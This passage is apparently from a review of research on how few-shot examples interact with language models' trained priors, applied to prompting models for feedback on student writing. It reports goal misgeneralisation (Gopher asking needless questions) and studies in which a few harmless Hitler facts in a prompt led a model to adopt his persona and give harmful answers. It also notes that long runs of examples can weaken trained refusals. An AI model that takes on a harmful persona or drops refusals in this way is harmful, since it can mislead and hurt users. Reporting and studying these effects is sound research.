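These gains are large, but before symbol tuning the models scored far below chance because they kept giving the true labels. Afterwards, their average was still not significantly better than guessing, though they clearly followed the flipped labels on some datasets. Symbol tuning brought the models back to about the level of the original PaLM, or slightly above it.

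This made the smallest model worse at ordinary tasks. With normal labels and an instruction, its accuracy fell from 63.9% to 57.6%, while the two larger models improved by one or two percentage points. Wei, Hou and colleagues suggest that the smallest model had overfitted and lost some of its prior knowledge.

Symbol tuning changes a model's weights, so it is no use to someone who can only write prompts. A correction by Jang, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Rectifying Demonstration Shortcut in In-Context Learning*, leaves the weights alone. It adapts contextual calibration, using the prompt's own examples in place of an empty input:

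1. Take one example out of the prompt and run its input as though it were the new case, with the other examples still in place.
2. Record the probability of each label, then repeat with the words of the input in random order.
3. Do this for every example and average the results.
4. Divide the label probabilities for the real new case by these averages, and choose the label with the highest result.

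This raised GPT-J's average F1 score (an accuracy measure that reflects both missed cases and false alarms) from 0.40 to 0.49 across 27 datasets with arbitrary labels. Flipped labels would be a harder test.

### Adding more examples

When a few examples fail to make a model act against what it has learned, adding more can help only up to a point. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, gave models from the Llama, Llama 2 and Falcon families as many examples as their context windows allowed. When the labels contradicted what the models had learned in training, performance improved for a while and then levelled off. Extra wording in the prompt helped, but no wording they tried fully overcame the models' preference for what they had learned.

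The same models could learn a new rule that didn't contradict their training. Kossen and colleagues collected private messages between two of the paper's authors, which could not have been in any training data, and asked the models to identify who wrote each one. Llama 2 did significantly better than guessing, and larger versions did better still. The difficulty seems to come more from contradicting an existing preference than from learning something from the prompt.

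Agarwal and colleagues reported in 2024 that hundreds of examples could reverse a prior that a few examples had not changed. Bigelow and colleagues later ran a version of this test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model that was undecided after eight examples in Krishna Kumar's experiment. They gave it up to 128 examples of sentences from financial news labelled positive, neutral or negative, with the three labels swapped. The model came to give the swapped labels, following the S-shaped curve that their formula predicts, but it needed far more examples than it had needed to adopt a persona.

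However, Kossen and colleagues found a plateau, so adding more examples may not always work. Their models were older and could take fewer examples, though, and they judged success partly by the probabilities behind the answers, which can still show uncertainty after most of the answers have changed.

The effect of wrong examples also grows with their number when they include written-out reasoning. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought*, kept the reasoning in each example correct but changed the final answer. With four or five such examples, accuracy hardly changed. With 40, an eight-billion-parameter model had begun to reverse its answers to yes-or-no questions about coin flips. On maths problems and questions about dates, accuracy fell more gradually, to roughly half its original level.

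Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to the open range of possible answers. However, they had replaced the maths answers with random numbers and the dates with random dates, so those examples contained no alternative rule to learn. The experiment shows that many bad examples can disrupt open-ended answers, but it provides little evidence on whether many good ones can redirect them.

Long runs of examples can also weaken refusals that a model learned in training.

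### Conflicts in written answers

There seem to be no published flipped-label tests of the leading closed models of 2026. The nearest evidence from a former frontier model comes from *On the Role of Model Prior in Real-World Inductive Reasoning* (Liu, Yu and He, 2024), which mainly used GPT-4o. The study is also useful because the model had to write something instead of choosing a label.

The researchers showed GPT-4o 30 examples from two groups, such as funny and unfunny Reddit posts, and asked it to write hypotheses about what set the first group apart. They judged each hypothesis by how well it helped a model classify new cases. With the simplest of their three methods, the best hypotheses gave an average accuracy of 68.56% when GPT-4o had seen examples and 68.62% when it had seen only a description of the task. Human judges compared pairs of hypotheses for three of the five datasets and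 slightly preferred those written without examples.

Flipping the labels made little difference either. On most datasets, accuracy stayed within about three points of the score without examples. The largest drop, about 4.5 points, was on a set of genuine and fake hotel reviews.

This is discouraging for anyone hoping to change what a model writes with examples, but there are two reasons for caution. First, the prompt told GPT-4o what the task was, and a person asked to explain what makes posts funny might also treat 30 flipped labels as mistakes. Second, the hypotheses can change with little effect on accuracy. On the hotel reviews, flipping the labels changed nearly half of the predictions, but many of the changes cancelled out.

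A habit may also be hard to change because training has weakened the alternatives. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) describes models trained towards one side of a disagreement about values, such as individual choice against loyalty to a group. When instructed to answer from the other side, the models succeeded less often the more training they had received. The training used only multiple-choice questions, but the effect also appeared in free-form answers, though later.

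In most of the failures, the model could no longer identify which of two answers matched the view it was supposed to take. Models much less often refused outright to give the matching answer. When Dierking and colleagues trained the models further, only to recognise the two views, the models regained much of the lost ability and their default answers mostly stayed the same.

They used instructions instead of examples, and deliberately made the training more one-sided than a commercial model's. But a developer could adapt their method to test a model that gives feedback. Before writing more examples, the developer could show the model two comments on the same draft and ask which one addresses what the reader needs to know. If the model can't identify the right one, examples of such comments are unlikely to help much.

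### From reversing a label to changing feedback

Each flipped label is strong evidence of a reversed rule. If a model gives a review a 95% chance of being positive, the label "negative" is 19 times more likely under the reversed rule than under the usual one. An ideal reasoner that started with odds of a million to one against the reversed rule would need only five such examples to favour it, since 19⁵ is about 2.5 million. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was still undecided after eight, so models evidently give examples much less weight than this or start with an even stronger prior.

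A comment on a student's draft is weaker evidence than a flipped label, but the model's prior against a broad conception of feedback should also be weaker, because many teachers ask students about their readers and hardly anyone writes "positive" to mean "negative". These differences have opposite effects on how readily the model follows the examples, and flipped-label results can't show which matters more.

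Feedback also involves many choices at once, such as what to comment on and how much to leave to the student. In a flipped-label test the model either changes its one-word answer or doesn't, but examples of feedback may change some of these choices and not others. The mechanism that Gao and Gao found probably doesn't apply directly to feedback either, because it starts to work only when a label appears more than once in the prompt, and good comments seldom repeat each other.

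The closest equivalent to a flipped label would be an example in which the teacher passes over an obvious fault of style to comment on something more important. But a prompt made up entirely of such examples could teach the model never to mention style. A complete reversal counts as success in a flipped-label test, but in feedback it would only replace one narrow rule with another. A student whose sentences were impossible to follow would then get a question about the audience.

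Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in a test with pictures, reported in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*. When a model is shown a peacock with three legs and asked how many legs are visible, it often answers two, because peacocks have two. The researchers gave models examples with other animals, mixing ordinary pictures with altered ones where possible. Counting the legs in the picture gives the right answer for both kinds, whereas always giving an unexpected number works only for the altered ones.

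They tested five tasks of this sort, including the colours of animals and the shapes of road signs. Sixteen examples raised the accuracy of the largest model, with 235 billion parameters, by 27.2 points on altered pictures and 2.9 points on ordinary ones. The 32-billion-parameter model gained 15.1 points on altered pictures and lost 1.6 on ordinary ones. Smaller models gained less, and an eight-billion-parameter model became worse at judging which way an object in an altered picture was facing.

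The examples led the larger models to use the picture where they had relied on what is usually true, without making them avoid answers that are usually true. This is much closer to broadening a model's conception of a task than reversing a label is. The evidence is limited to questions with a short list of possible answers, and Wang, Wu and colleagues found that examples helped less where the model was poor at the visual task itself. Counting was the hardest of the five tasks, and on it the largest model gained 29.4 points on altered pictures but lost 6.3 points on ordinary ones.

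The equivalent for feedback would be to include some drafts where the teacher ignores a style problem because something else matters more, and others where she comments on style because it stops the reader from understanding. The only rule that fits both kinds of example is to look at what the draft needs.

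## Teaching a broad task instead of a surface pattern

Any set of examples fits more than one rule. If a prompt contains five drafts, each with a comment that is a question about the reader, the rule could be "ask about the reader", "ask a question" or "comment on whatever the draft most needs". All three rules fit the five examples but can lead to different comments on a sixth draft.

Adding more examples of the same kind doesn't help the model distinguish between rules that fit every example equally well. In the Bayesian account, the odds between two such rules stay the same however many examples the prompt contains, so which rule the model favours depends on its prior.

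Examples in a small set can also share features by chance. Suppose a comment can have 100 features, such as ending with a question or mentioning the first paragraph, and each appears in half of a teacher's comments. If the features are independent, about three of them (100/2⁵) will appear in all five examples by chance. With ten examples, the expected number falls to 0.1. But if every draft comes from the same assignment, the examples can all share a feature no matter how many there are.

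### Examples that fit two rules

In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) measured which rule a model follows when the examples fit more than one. One of their prompts contained eight favourable film reviews labelled 1 and eight unfavourable restaurant reviews labelled 0, so the label could stand for either the reviewer's opinion or the subject. They then gave the model 1,200 reviews on which the two rules disagreed, such as favourable restaurant reviews, and counted how often its answers matched each rule. A model with no preference would match each rule 50% of the time.

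The tests used two versions of GPT-3, the base model davinci and the instruction-tuned text-davinci-002. The tuned model followed opinion rather than subject in 92.4% of cases, and opinion rather than the final punctuation mark in 99.1%. The base model followed opinion rather than subject in 56.1% of cases, close to an even split.

The models differed more on pairs of texts. In one task, the label could show either whether one sentence implies another or something less relevant, such as whether the two share words. The tuned model followed the implication rule 66.1% of the time and the base model 31.9%. Si and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may have included similar tasks. This prior helps a developer who wants the usual version of a task, but for feedback on writing, the usual version may be the error correction the developer is trying to avoid.

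The researchers tried four ways of getting the models to follow the rule they favoured less. They replaced half of the examples with ones that fitted only the intended rule, used meaningful labels such as "short" and "long", stated the rule in an instruction, or added a fixed explanation to each example. For punctuation, the explanation was "The review ends with an exclamation mark. Therefore, the answer is 1." The table shows the percentage of cases in which text-davinci-002 followed the intended rule instead of opinion.

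| Intended rule | Ambiguous examples | Half replaced | Meaningful labels | Instruction | Explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film or restaurant | 7.6 | 99.3 | 99.5 | 98.9 | 73.6 |
| Short or long | 1.4 | 23.9 | 72.3 | 18.9 | 57.4 |
| Words in capitals | 1.6 | 43.8 | 12.8 | 38.3 | 44.0 |
| Final punctuation | 0.9 | 2.0 | 3.4 | about 15 | 49.5 |

Eight examples that contradicted the opinion rule switched the model almost completely to the subject rule, but they had almost no effect when the intended rule was punctuation. Explanations had the largest effect for punctuation, although at 49.5% the model had only stopped favouring either rule. Averaged over all the tasks, explanations moved the tuned model by 33.8 points, compared with 24.2 for instructions and 21.1 for the replaced examples. For the base model, the replaced examples worked best (18.6 points) and instructions made it slightly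 worse.

These models are old, and every task had two labels, but the pattern is still mildly encouraging for feedback. What a reader needs to know depends on meaning, so it is probably closer to "film or restaurant" than to "exclamation mark or full stop".

### Needless questions

A model can also apply the wrong rule competently. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) gave DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model Gopher ten example conversations about evaluating expressions such as j + o − 6. In each conversation, a computer asked for the value of each letter and then gave the answer. Every expression had exactly two letters.

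Gopher handled sums with one or three unknowns, so it had not simply learned to ask two questions. But when given 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?", even though the instruction at the top of the prompt covered sums with no unknowns and called for questions only about unknown values. After the user replied that 6 was 6, Gopher gave the correct answer, 8.

Shah and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. A system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them for a goal that only happened to match the intended one in the cases it learned from. Gopher could do the arithmetic but behaved as though it had to ask at least one question before answering. A feedback prompt could fail in the same way. If every example draft is missing something and every comment asks for it, the model may ask for an addition even when a draft is complete.

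Adding a sum without letters is the obvious fix, but the researchers did not report trying it. Their evidence that variety helps comes from programs that learn games by trial and error. In CoinRun, a program has to reach a coin, which is normally at the far right of the level. A program trained with the coin there ran to the right-hand end and usually ignored a coin placed elsewhere. When the researchers varied the coin's position within the last fifth of the level during training, the program learned to find it anywhere. This training changes the program's weights, which a prompt does not, so the result supports varying the examples in a prompt only by analogy.

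### Misleading examples and larger models

The Inverse Scaling Prize was a public contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. Eleven entries won prizes, and *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) attributes the effect in two of them to few-shot examples that were correct but misleading.

One of these tasks, Hindsight Neglect, asks whether someone was right to take a bet. In the final question, David has a 94% chance of losing 50 dollars and a 6% chance of winning 5. His expected result is:

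```
0.06 × 5 − 0.94 × 50 = −46.7 dollars
```

David wins, but it was still a bad bet. In the ten examples before this question, every good bet wins and every bad bet loses, so a model can answer them all correctly by looking only at the outcome. Small models guessed at random, while many larger models scored well below chance, apparently because they were good enough to learn the outcome rule.

In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) ran the task on larger models from Google's PaLM family. They also tried adding one solved problem to the prompt, including its own examples and final question. Its solution gave either the answer alone or the reasoning as well. The figures are percentage accuracy.

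| Prompt | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 46.7 | 20.0 | 44.8 | 88.3 |
| With one solved problem | 54.0 | 14.0 | 61.3 | 86.7 |
| With the same problem and its reasoning | 54.9 | 56.5 | 90.8 | 97.1 |

The largest model mostly avoided the trap without help, and GPT-4 also did well. Wei, Kim and colleagues suggest that small models can follow neither rule, medium-sized ones can follow the easy rule, and large ones can do the real task, but they did not test this directly. The solved problem alone made the eight-billion-parameter model slightly worse, but the reasoning raised its score by more than 40 points. Some of that gain must come from the model writing out its own reasoning before answering, which it did only in the last condition.

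The other task, Repetitive Algebra, shows nine sums whose answer is 39 and then one whose answer is 35. The correct answer to the next sum is 39 again. In three model families, including GPT-3, larger models did worse, and McKenzie and colleagues found that larger models tended to copy the most recent answer. PaLM improved steadily with size, from 22.0% to 90.6%, and GPT-4 was nearly perfect. However, a model that copied the most common answer would also give 39, so a high score doesn't prove that a model did the arithmetic.

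The models of late 2026 are far more capable than GPT-4 and should find both tasks easy, but feedback has no single correct answer that could show a set of examples to be misleading. More thinking doesn't always help either. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) presents tasks designed so that models do worse when they reason for longer.

### Six facts about one person

In all these cases, the model learned something narrower than its examples were meant to teach. A model can also learn something broader. In early 2026, Berczi, Kim and colleagues reported in *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation* that a few narrow examples changed a model's answers on unrelated subjects.

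Researchers had previously fine-tuned models on harmless facts about Adolf Hitler, written as questions and first-person answers. The answers included a birthplace in Austria near the German border, favourite music and daily habits. No single fact identified him, and none was about politics or ethics. The fine-tuned models nevertheless took on his persona and gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. Berczi and colleagues tested whether the same facts would have this effect when used as examples in a prompt.

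They gave Llama 3.3 70B up to 32 of these facts and then asked it one more question. Five of the test questions were about identity, such as the model's name and year of birth. Another five were unrelated to the facts, such as what it would do as ruler of the world and whom it would invite to a dinner party of historical figures. The researchers asked each question 20 times for each number of facts, in separate conversations. They used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether the identity answers matched Hitler and to score the unrelated answers for alignment from 0 to 100, where a low score means harmful views.

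With about six facts, half of the identity answers matched Hitler, and by 15 facts nearly all did. The rise followed the S-shaped curve of Bigelow and colleagues' formula. During this rise, the alignment score on the five unrelated questions fell from about 92 to about 53, and with 32 facts it was 20 to 30.

The size of the effect depended on the questions and the model. On a wider set of 38 questions, Llama's score fell only from about 91 to 74, because the persona made little difference to many of the answers. GPT-4.1 identified as Hitler in up to about 90% of answers, but its alignment score fell only to between 70 and 80. Of the three open models tested, Llama changed soonest and GPT-OSS 120B was the most resistant. Facts about American presidents also worked, with 32 facts leading to president-like answers 40 to 60% of the time.

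Other sets of examples, about German cities, Israeli dishes and the names of birds, had essentially no such effect, even with up to 90 examples in the prompt. Fine-tuning on these sets had changed models' behaviour in the earlier work. Berczi and colleagues think that examples in a prompt need to point to a coherent persona that the model's training text described at length.

Their explanation is again Bayesian. A model could explain each fact separately, as an odd answer to one question, or explain them all as answers from a single person. Suppose, for illustration, that each of six unrelated facts fits one person in ten. Only one person in a million then fits all six, so such a person is a far better explanation than six coincidences. A list of dishes doesn't point to one person in this way.

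### Role-play and opposing examples

When a reader of the post tried something similar, with 15 question-and-answer pairs in a single message, Llama's reply included a comment that the user seemed to be piecing together someone's profile. The reader suspected that the model was following an implied instruction to role-play. The researchers replied that they had seen this too, and agreed that a persona produced by a prompt is "largely role-play", but maintained that the model still takes on much of the character's typical behaviour. Their early results suggested that fine-tuning produces deeper personas.

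Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, reached a similar conclusion using the same kind of facts and the same Llama model. They tested 15 historical personas, including Charles Darwin, Marie Curie and several invented types such as a Victorian spiritualist. On average, the model adopted the persona in only 10.4% of identity answers when given six facts, and in 50.4% when given 32. Rates for individual personas ranged from 80–100% for the more famous figures to 0% for obscure ones.

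They also trained a probe to tell from the model's internal states whether a statement is true. For each persona they tested false statements that the person would have believed, such as Darwin's belief that an invisible "aether" carries light. Examples in the prompt changed the model's answers but barely changed how it represented the truth of these statements. (Such probes may partly measure how plausible a statement is.)

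Role-play is less of a problem for feedback than it sounds, because a student needs a comment that suits the draft, whether or not the model is playing a good writing teacher. But the model has to stay in that role for drafts unlike those in the examples, and when the role conflicts with a habit from training.

Berczi and colleagues tested that second point in reverse. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 of the Hitler facts and then put opposing examples in the prompt, in which an AI assistant explained, for instance, that it has no body and so doesn't wear glasses. They measured how much of the lost alignment came back:

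```
share recovered = (score with opposing examples − score without them)
                  / (normal score − score without them)
```

The opposing examples recovered 68% of the gap when the model had been fine-tuned for two passes through the training data, but only 14% after five passes. If the persona had lowered a normal score of 90 to 50 (invented figures), the examples would raise it to about 77 after two passes and 56 after five. With only four or eight opposing examples, the model fine-tuned for one or two passes identified as Hitler more often than with none. The researchers think the question-and-answer format triggered the trained behaviour before the content had any effect.

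In another experiment, GPT-4.1 was trained to show the persona only when special tags surrounded the question. Opposing examples with the tags reduced the persona from 60% to 0%, while opposing examples without them raised it to 72%. This is another reason to give example drafts the same labels and layout as the real requests.

How the prompt presents the examples can also matter. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026), Liu, Wang and colleagues gave models a few harmful answers on one subject. When the prompt presented these answers as examples of how to respond, a susceptible model gave many more harmful answers on other subjects, but it gave hardly any when the prompt presented the same text as documents to consult. Several other leading models showed no difference.

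These results suggest that a few examples can have a broad effect when they point to something the model already represents as a whole. The model may well represent "a thoughtful writing teacher" this way, since such teachers have written a great deal about their work. It is less likely to represent one particular teacher at one school this way, as with an obscure historical figure. The examples may also bring in unwanted traits, as the Hitler facts did. The stereotypical English teacher corrects grammar in red ink, so examples that merely sound like a teacher could strengthen the habit they were meant to weaken.

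### Varied examples, contrasting pairs and reasons

The most direct remedy is to add examples that the unwanted rule would get wrong. Si and colleagues did this for labels by replacing examples, and the mix of ordinary and altered animal pictures did it for counting legs. The Bayesian argument about personas also supports using varied examples, since five comments on different topics are hard to explain unless each comment depends on its draft.

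Another remedy is to show a worse answer beside the better one. Gao and Das (*Customizing Language Model Responses with Contrastive In-Context Learning*, 2024) used questions from a cooking site and a Reddit forum, each with a popular and an unpopular answer. In their fullest version, the model first described how the preferred answers differed from the others and then answered a new question. They compared this with ordinary few-shot prompts on GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4.

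The fullest version did best in most cases. On the Reddit questions, ChatGPT's answers with two ordinary examples beat its answers without examples about 64% of the time, and the contrasting version raised this to 76%. On the cooking questions, ordinary examples didn't obviously improve the answers, and contrasting ones improved them slightly. The pairs alone often worked better than the written analysis alone.

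When Gao and Das took the worse answer from the model itself, prompted without examples, the results were as good as with worse answers written by people, and sometimes better. This is convenient for feedback, because a model's default comment shows the convention it has learned. A pair also rules out some explanations for the teacher's preference. If both comments are two sentences long and address the same draft, neither their length nor the draft's subject can explain why the teacher prefers one.

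The evidence has weaknesses. Votes measure popularity, which depends partly on when somebody posted an answer. Most of the scoring was automatic, and GPT-4's scores agreed only moderately with human ratings (correlations of 0.65 and 0.58). The models are also old, and current ones might need the contrast less.

The third remedy is to include the reason for each answer. According to Si and colleagues, Lampinen and colleagues (2022) showed that good explanations written by people can improve a model's answers. In *Using Natural Language Explanations to Improve Robustness of In-context Learning*, He, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested explanations on eight datasets of deliberately tricky questions about whether one sentence implies or paraphrases another. They wrote a few explanations by hand and had the model generate more from them. Across five models, this raised accuracy by more than 6% over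 the alternatives, which included using only the handwritten explanations.

He and colleagues also compared explanations with methods for selecting better examples. These methods do well when the test questions resemble the examples, but they were 8% less accurate than explanations on the tricky questions. A developer who tests a prompt only on drafts like those in the examples could therefore miss the benefit of giving reasons.

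An explanation partly works as an instruction, because it names the feature that matters. It also shows how to apply that feature to a particular case, which a general instruction doesn't. In Si and colleagues' experiment, the model wrote its own explanation before each new answer, so it had to mention the punctuation before giving a label. Si and colleagues tested their remedies one at a time, but Gao and Das's results suggest that examples and analysis work better together.

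### Five comments on thesis statements

Suppose a teacher chooses five drafts with comments as examples, all from a unit on persuasive essays, and every comment is about the thesis statement, the sentence that gives an essay's main claim.

| Draft | Example comment |
|---|---|
| Gives reasons for and against school uniform but takes no side | You've been fair to both sides. Which one won you over? |
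| Begins "This essay is about zoos" | I know your topic now. What do you want me to think about it? |
| Begins by saying homework has good and bad points | Most things do. Is homework worth it? |
| Leaves its opinion on phones until the last line | Your last line is what you really think. Try it as your first. |
| Asks for free lunches, then says parents should pay | Those can't both be right. Which do you mean? |

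Each comment addresses the most serious problem in its draft, so the examples fit the broad rule "comment on whatever most stops the draft from doing its job". But they also fit "ask for a clearer thesis statement" and "ask what the student thinks". A model that follows the thesis rule may make the same kind of mistake as "What's 6?" and respond to a story about a lost dog by asking the student to state the main point in the first paragraph.

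The examples may even favour the narrow thesis rule. Suppose it gives each of these comments a probability of 0.9, while the broad rule gives it 0.6, because a good teacher might have picked another problem. Each example then makes the narrow rule 1.5 times likelier relative to the broad one, and all five together make it 7.6 times likelier (1.5⁵). A sixth comment, about a false claim in an essay whose thesis is also weak, might have a probability of 0.6 under the broad rule and 0.05 under the narrow one. On these invented figures, it would make the broad rule 12 times likelier relative to the narrow one, which more than cancels the effect of the other five.

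A revised set of five could look like this:

| Draft | What the comment addresses | Narrow rule it counts against |
|---|---|---|
| The uniform essay that takes no side | The missing opinion | Never mention the thesis |
| The same essay with a clear opinion, but with two reasons that are really one | The repeated reason | Always ask for a clearer thesis |
| An essay against zoos with a vague opening and a false claim | The false claim | If the thesis is weak, deal with it first |
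| A story about a lost dog that gives away the ending in its first line | The lost suspense | Treat every draft as an essay |
| A report on growing cress whose conclusion makes no sense as written | The confusing sentence | Comment on the opening, or never mention grammar |

The two uniform essays make a useful pair because they differ in little except the opinion and the reasons, yet the comment changes. The zoo essay is the most informative of the five, since the teacher passes over the very fault that the narrow rule looks for. A worse comment and a reason make that choice explicit:

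```
<example>
  <input>Purpose: persuade your class that zoos should close.
  Zoos are a big topic. Every animal in a zoo was caught in the
  wild, so if we close the zoos they can all go home.</input>
  <less_useful>Your first sentence is vague. Try stating your
  opinion there.</less_useful>
  <reason>The opening is vague, but the class will still see which
  side the student is on. The second sentence is false, and the
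  whole argument depends on it.</reason>
  <output>Your argument needs the animals to have a wild home to go
  back to. Find out where most zoo animals are born, then see what
  you'd change.</output>
</example>
```

The developer can get the less useful comment by running the prompt without examples on the draft. The less useful comments should not all be about the thesis, or the model may learn to avoid discussing it. For the uniform essay that takes no side, the less useful comment could be about sentence openings. The model should write its own reason before each new comment, and the application should show the student only the comment.

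All five comments in the revised set still point out a fault, just as all ten of Gopher's sums had letters in them, so the model might invent a fault in a draft that has none worth mentioning. A sixth example should therefore show a draft that needs no changes, with a comment that only tells the student what worked.

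## Writing feedback as a test case

In 2026, researchers at the University of Pittsburgh released two collections of comments that teachers had written on university students' drafts. They compared these with comments from language models and found that adding examples to the prompt mostly didn't make the models' comments more like the teachers'. Studies that measured other things, such as which feedback students prefer, found more benefit from examples.

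### What models comment on

The newer collection, FEEDTYPE, came out in September 2026. In *Evaluating Feedback Focus and Pedagogical Adaptivity in LLM-Generated Feedback on Student Writing*, Almousa, Peyghambari Oskoui and colleagues (2026) took 1,966 paragraphs from first-year courses in composition, fiction and English as a second language, each with exactly one comment from the student's teacher. Six models each wrote one comment on every paragraph, and the researchers sorted all the comments into seven types. The comments in this table are invented and respond to the letter about the school library.

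| Type | What the comment does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Task constraints | Refers to the goals or requirements of the assignment | Is this how you'd talk to a head teacher? |
| Concepts | Explains an idea the student needs | A persuasive letter asks its reader to do something. |
| Elaboration | Asks for more detail or development | What do people use the quiet tables for? |
| Clarification | Asks what something means | Who are "they" in this sentence? |
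| Mistakes | Identifies an error in grammar, wording, organisation or logic | Four sentences start the same way. |
| Praise | Encourages without suggesting a change | I can picture those quiet tables. |
| Other | Fits no single type | 🙂 |

A Gemini model did most of the sorting. On a test set of 100 comments, it agreed with the majority of three human judges about as well as the judges agreed with each other.

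With a plain prompt, more than half of the comments from Gemini 2 Flash, the largest Qwen2.5 model and the smaller of two Mistral models were requests for elaboration. Llama 3.1 was the only one of the six models to focus mainly on errors, with more than 60% of its comments about mistakes. A focus on elaboration was more common, and it can be just as narrow. The teachers spread their comments more evenly.

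One student wrote about the bands, books and television shows she and her twin were obsessed with. The teacher liked the details but asked what central idea they supported and who the essay was for. The feedback from both Llama and Gemini was to vary her sentences. The feedback from the smaller Mistral model was to add more specific details, which the teacher thought the paragraph already had.

The composition course shows how a teacher's comments change from draft to draft. The figures are percentages of all comments.

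| Source | Type of comment | First draft | Revised draft | Final draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Elaboration | 23.8 | 7.5 | 1.1 |
| Teacher | Mistakes | 10.7 | 23.8 | 3.2 |
| Teacher | Praise | 26.9 | 38.1 | 84.9 |
| Gemini | Elaboration | 53.3 | 65.3 | 47.5 |
| Gemini | Mistakes | 27.1 | 11.8 | 34.3 |
| Gemini | Praise | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Mistral-24B | Elaboration | 11.0 | 33.6 | 14.1 |
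| Mistral-24B | Mistakes | 39.8 | 25.4 | 38.4 |
| Mistral-24B | Praise | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Almousa and colleagues counted how many types of comment changed significantly from one draft to the next. In the teacher's feedback, five types changed at each step. Mistral-24B did best among the models, with four types changing at the first step and three at the second, and the researchers described its pattern as the closest to the teacher's.

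But their test detects any change, whatever its direction. When students revised, the teacher asked for less elaboration and pointed out more mistakes. Mistral-24B, Gemini, Llama and LearnLM (a Google model for teaching) did the reverse. On final drafts, the teacher almost stopped mentioning mistakes, while all four models mentioned them more often again. The models' comments did depend on the draft, but mostly not in the way the teacher's did, even though the prompt specified which draft it was and included the earlier comments.

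The teacher also commented differently on stronger and weaker essays. Praise made up 42% of the comments on essays with higher marks and 27% on those with lower marks, while comments about the assignment's requirements made up 18% and 30% respectively. No model showed a significant difference between the two groups in more than one type of comment.

These results on drafts and marks come from a single teacher. All six models are far weaker than the leading models of late 2026, which may behave differently.

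### The missing praise

For each of the six models, at most 0.2% of comments on the composition essays contained only praise. This is surprising because people often complain that chatbots flatter writers.

The prompt probably explains much of the difference. Its instructions were to write one short, constructive comment on the most important issue in the paragraph, without listing strengths and weaknesses. A model that follows those instructions is unlikely to answer "Nice", which was the teacher's entire comment on one paragraph of a final draft. The teacher also had less reason to ask for changes at that stage.

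The sorting rules also hid some praise, because a comment that praised one thing and criticised another counted as criticism. For example, Mistral-24B told one student that the repetition in a paragraph was effective and then suggested varying the sentences, and this comment was sorted under mistakes. The same rule applied to the teacher's comments, so it can't explain why the teacher so often gave only praise.

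A different prompt can produce the opposite result. In *Evaluation of Few-Shot AI-Generated Feedback on Case Reports in Physical Therapy Education* (2025), Sudo gave students feedback that Gemini 2.5 Pro had written without examples. Six of the nine students interviewed liked its praising tone, but two found the praise excessive, and three said the feedback lacked criticism.

The prompt is only part of the explanation, however. When Almousa and colleagues listed praise among the types of comment a model could give, Mistral-24B began to give praise, but Gemini never did, even with examples.

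A model can also flatter a writer and still find fault every time, so a student can get a compliment and a needless correction in the same reply. In *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments*, Wang, Makarova and colleagues (2025) asked people and three models to score literature reviews on nine criteria, with comments optional. The models always commented and identified a problem, whereas the people sometimes did neither.

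### Three prompts for the same paragraphs

Almousa and colleagues tested three prompts. The plain one gave the model the whole essay, the paragraph, the marking rubric, the stage of the draft and any earlier feedback. The second added the names and definitions of the seven types, and the third also added examples of each type.

To compare the models with the teachers, they used the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how different two sets of proportions are. It is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. If P is the model's proportions, T is the teachers' and M is the average of the two, then:

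```
JSD = ½ × D(P, M) + ½ × D(T, M)

D(P, M) = sum over types of  p × log₂(p / m)
```

Suppose there are only two types of comment. A model gives 90% elaboration and 10% praise, and a teacher gives 50% of each. The average is 70% and 30%, so:

```
Model to average:    0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.7) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.3) = 0.168
Teacher to average:  0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.7) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.3) = 0.126
JSD:                 (0.168 + 0.126) / 2 = 0.147
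```

If the model asked for elaboration every time, the divergence would rise to 0.311. The actual results for all seven types and all three courses are below.

| Model | Plain prompt | With definitions | With definitions and examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| LearnLM | 0.134 | 0.145 | 0.149 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.162 | 0.243 | 0.267 |
| Mistral-24B | 0.178 | 0.224 | 0.194 |
| Gemini 2 Flash | 0.182 | 0.190 | 0.280 |
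| Qwen2.5 | 0.188 | 0.268 | 0.238 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.270 | 0.245 | 0.240 |

Only Mistral-7B was closer to the teachers with examples than with the plain prompt, and it had started out the furthest away. But the definitions caused much of the movement away from the teachers. The last two columns differ only in the examples, and between them three models moved towards the teachers and three moved away. Gemini moved much further away, but the other changes were small.

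The choice of examples may be part of the reason. The third prompt contained examples of every type, according to the appendix, which doesn't give the number of each. If all seven types appeared equally often, the examples would have shown the model what each type looks like but not how often a teacher uses it. The composition teacher, for example, explained a concept in fewer than 1% of comments on first drafts. By the formula above, a model that used the seven types equally often would have a divergence of 0.17 from this teacher's comments on first drafts and 0.43 from those on final drafts.

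The appendix also doesn't state whether the examples included the students' paragraphs. Without them, a model could learn what praise sounds like but not when this teacher gives it. The experiment therefore tests whether a model can use a list of comment types, which is easier to put together than a set of drafts, each paired with the comment a teacher chose for it.

The divergence compares only overall proportions, so a model could match the teachers' exactly while praising the confused paragraphs and correcting the good ones.

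### Matching comments on the same paragraph

The other collection, from July 2026, supports a stricter comparison. Peyghambari Oskoui, Almousa and colleagues (2026), in *SEFORA*, collected 564 drafts with their teachers' comments and checked whether a model made the same points as the teacher about the same paragraph. Their method has three steps:

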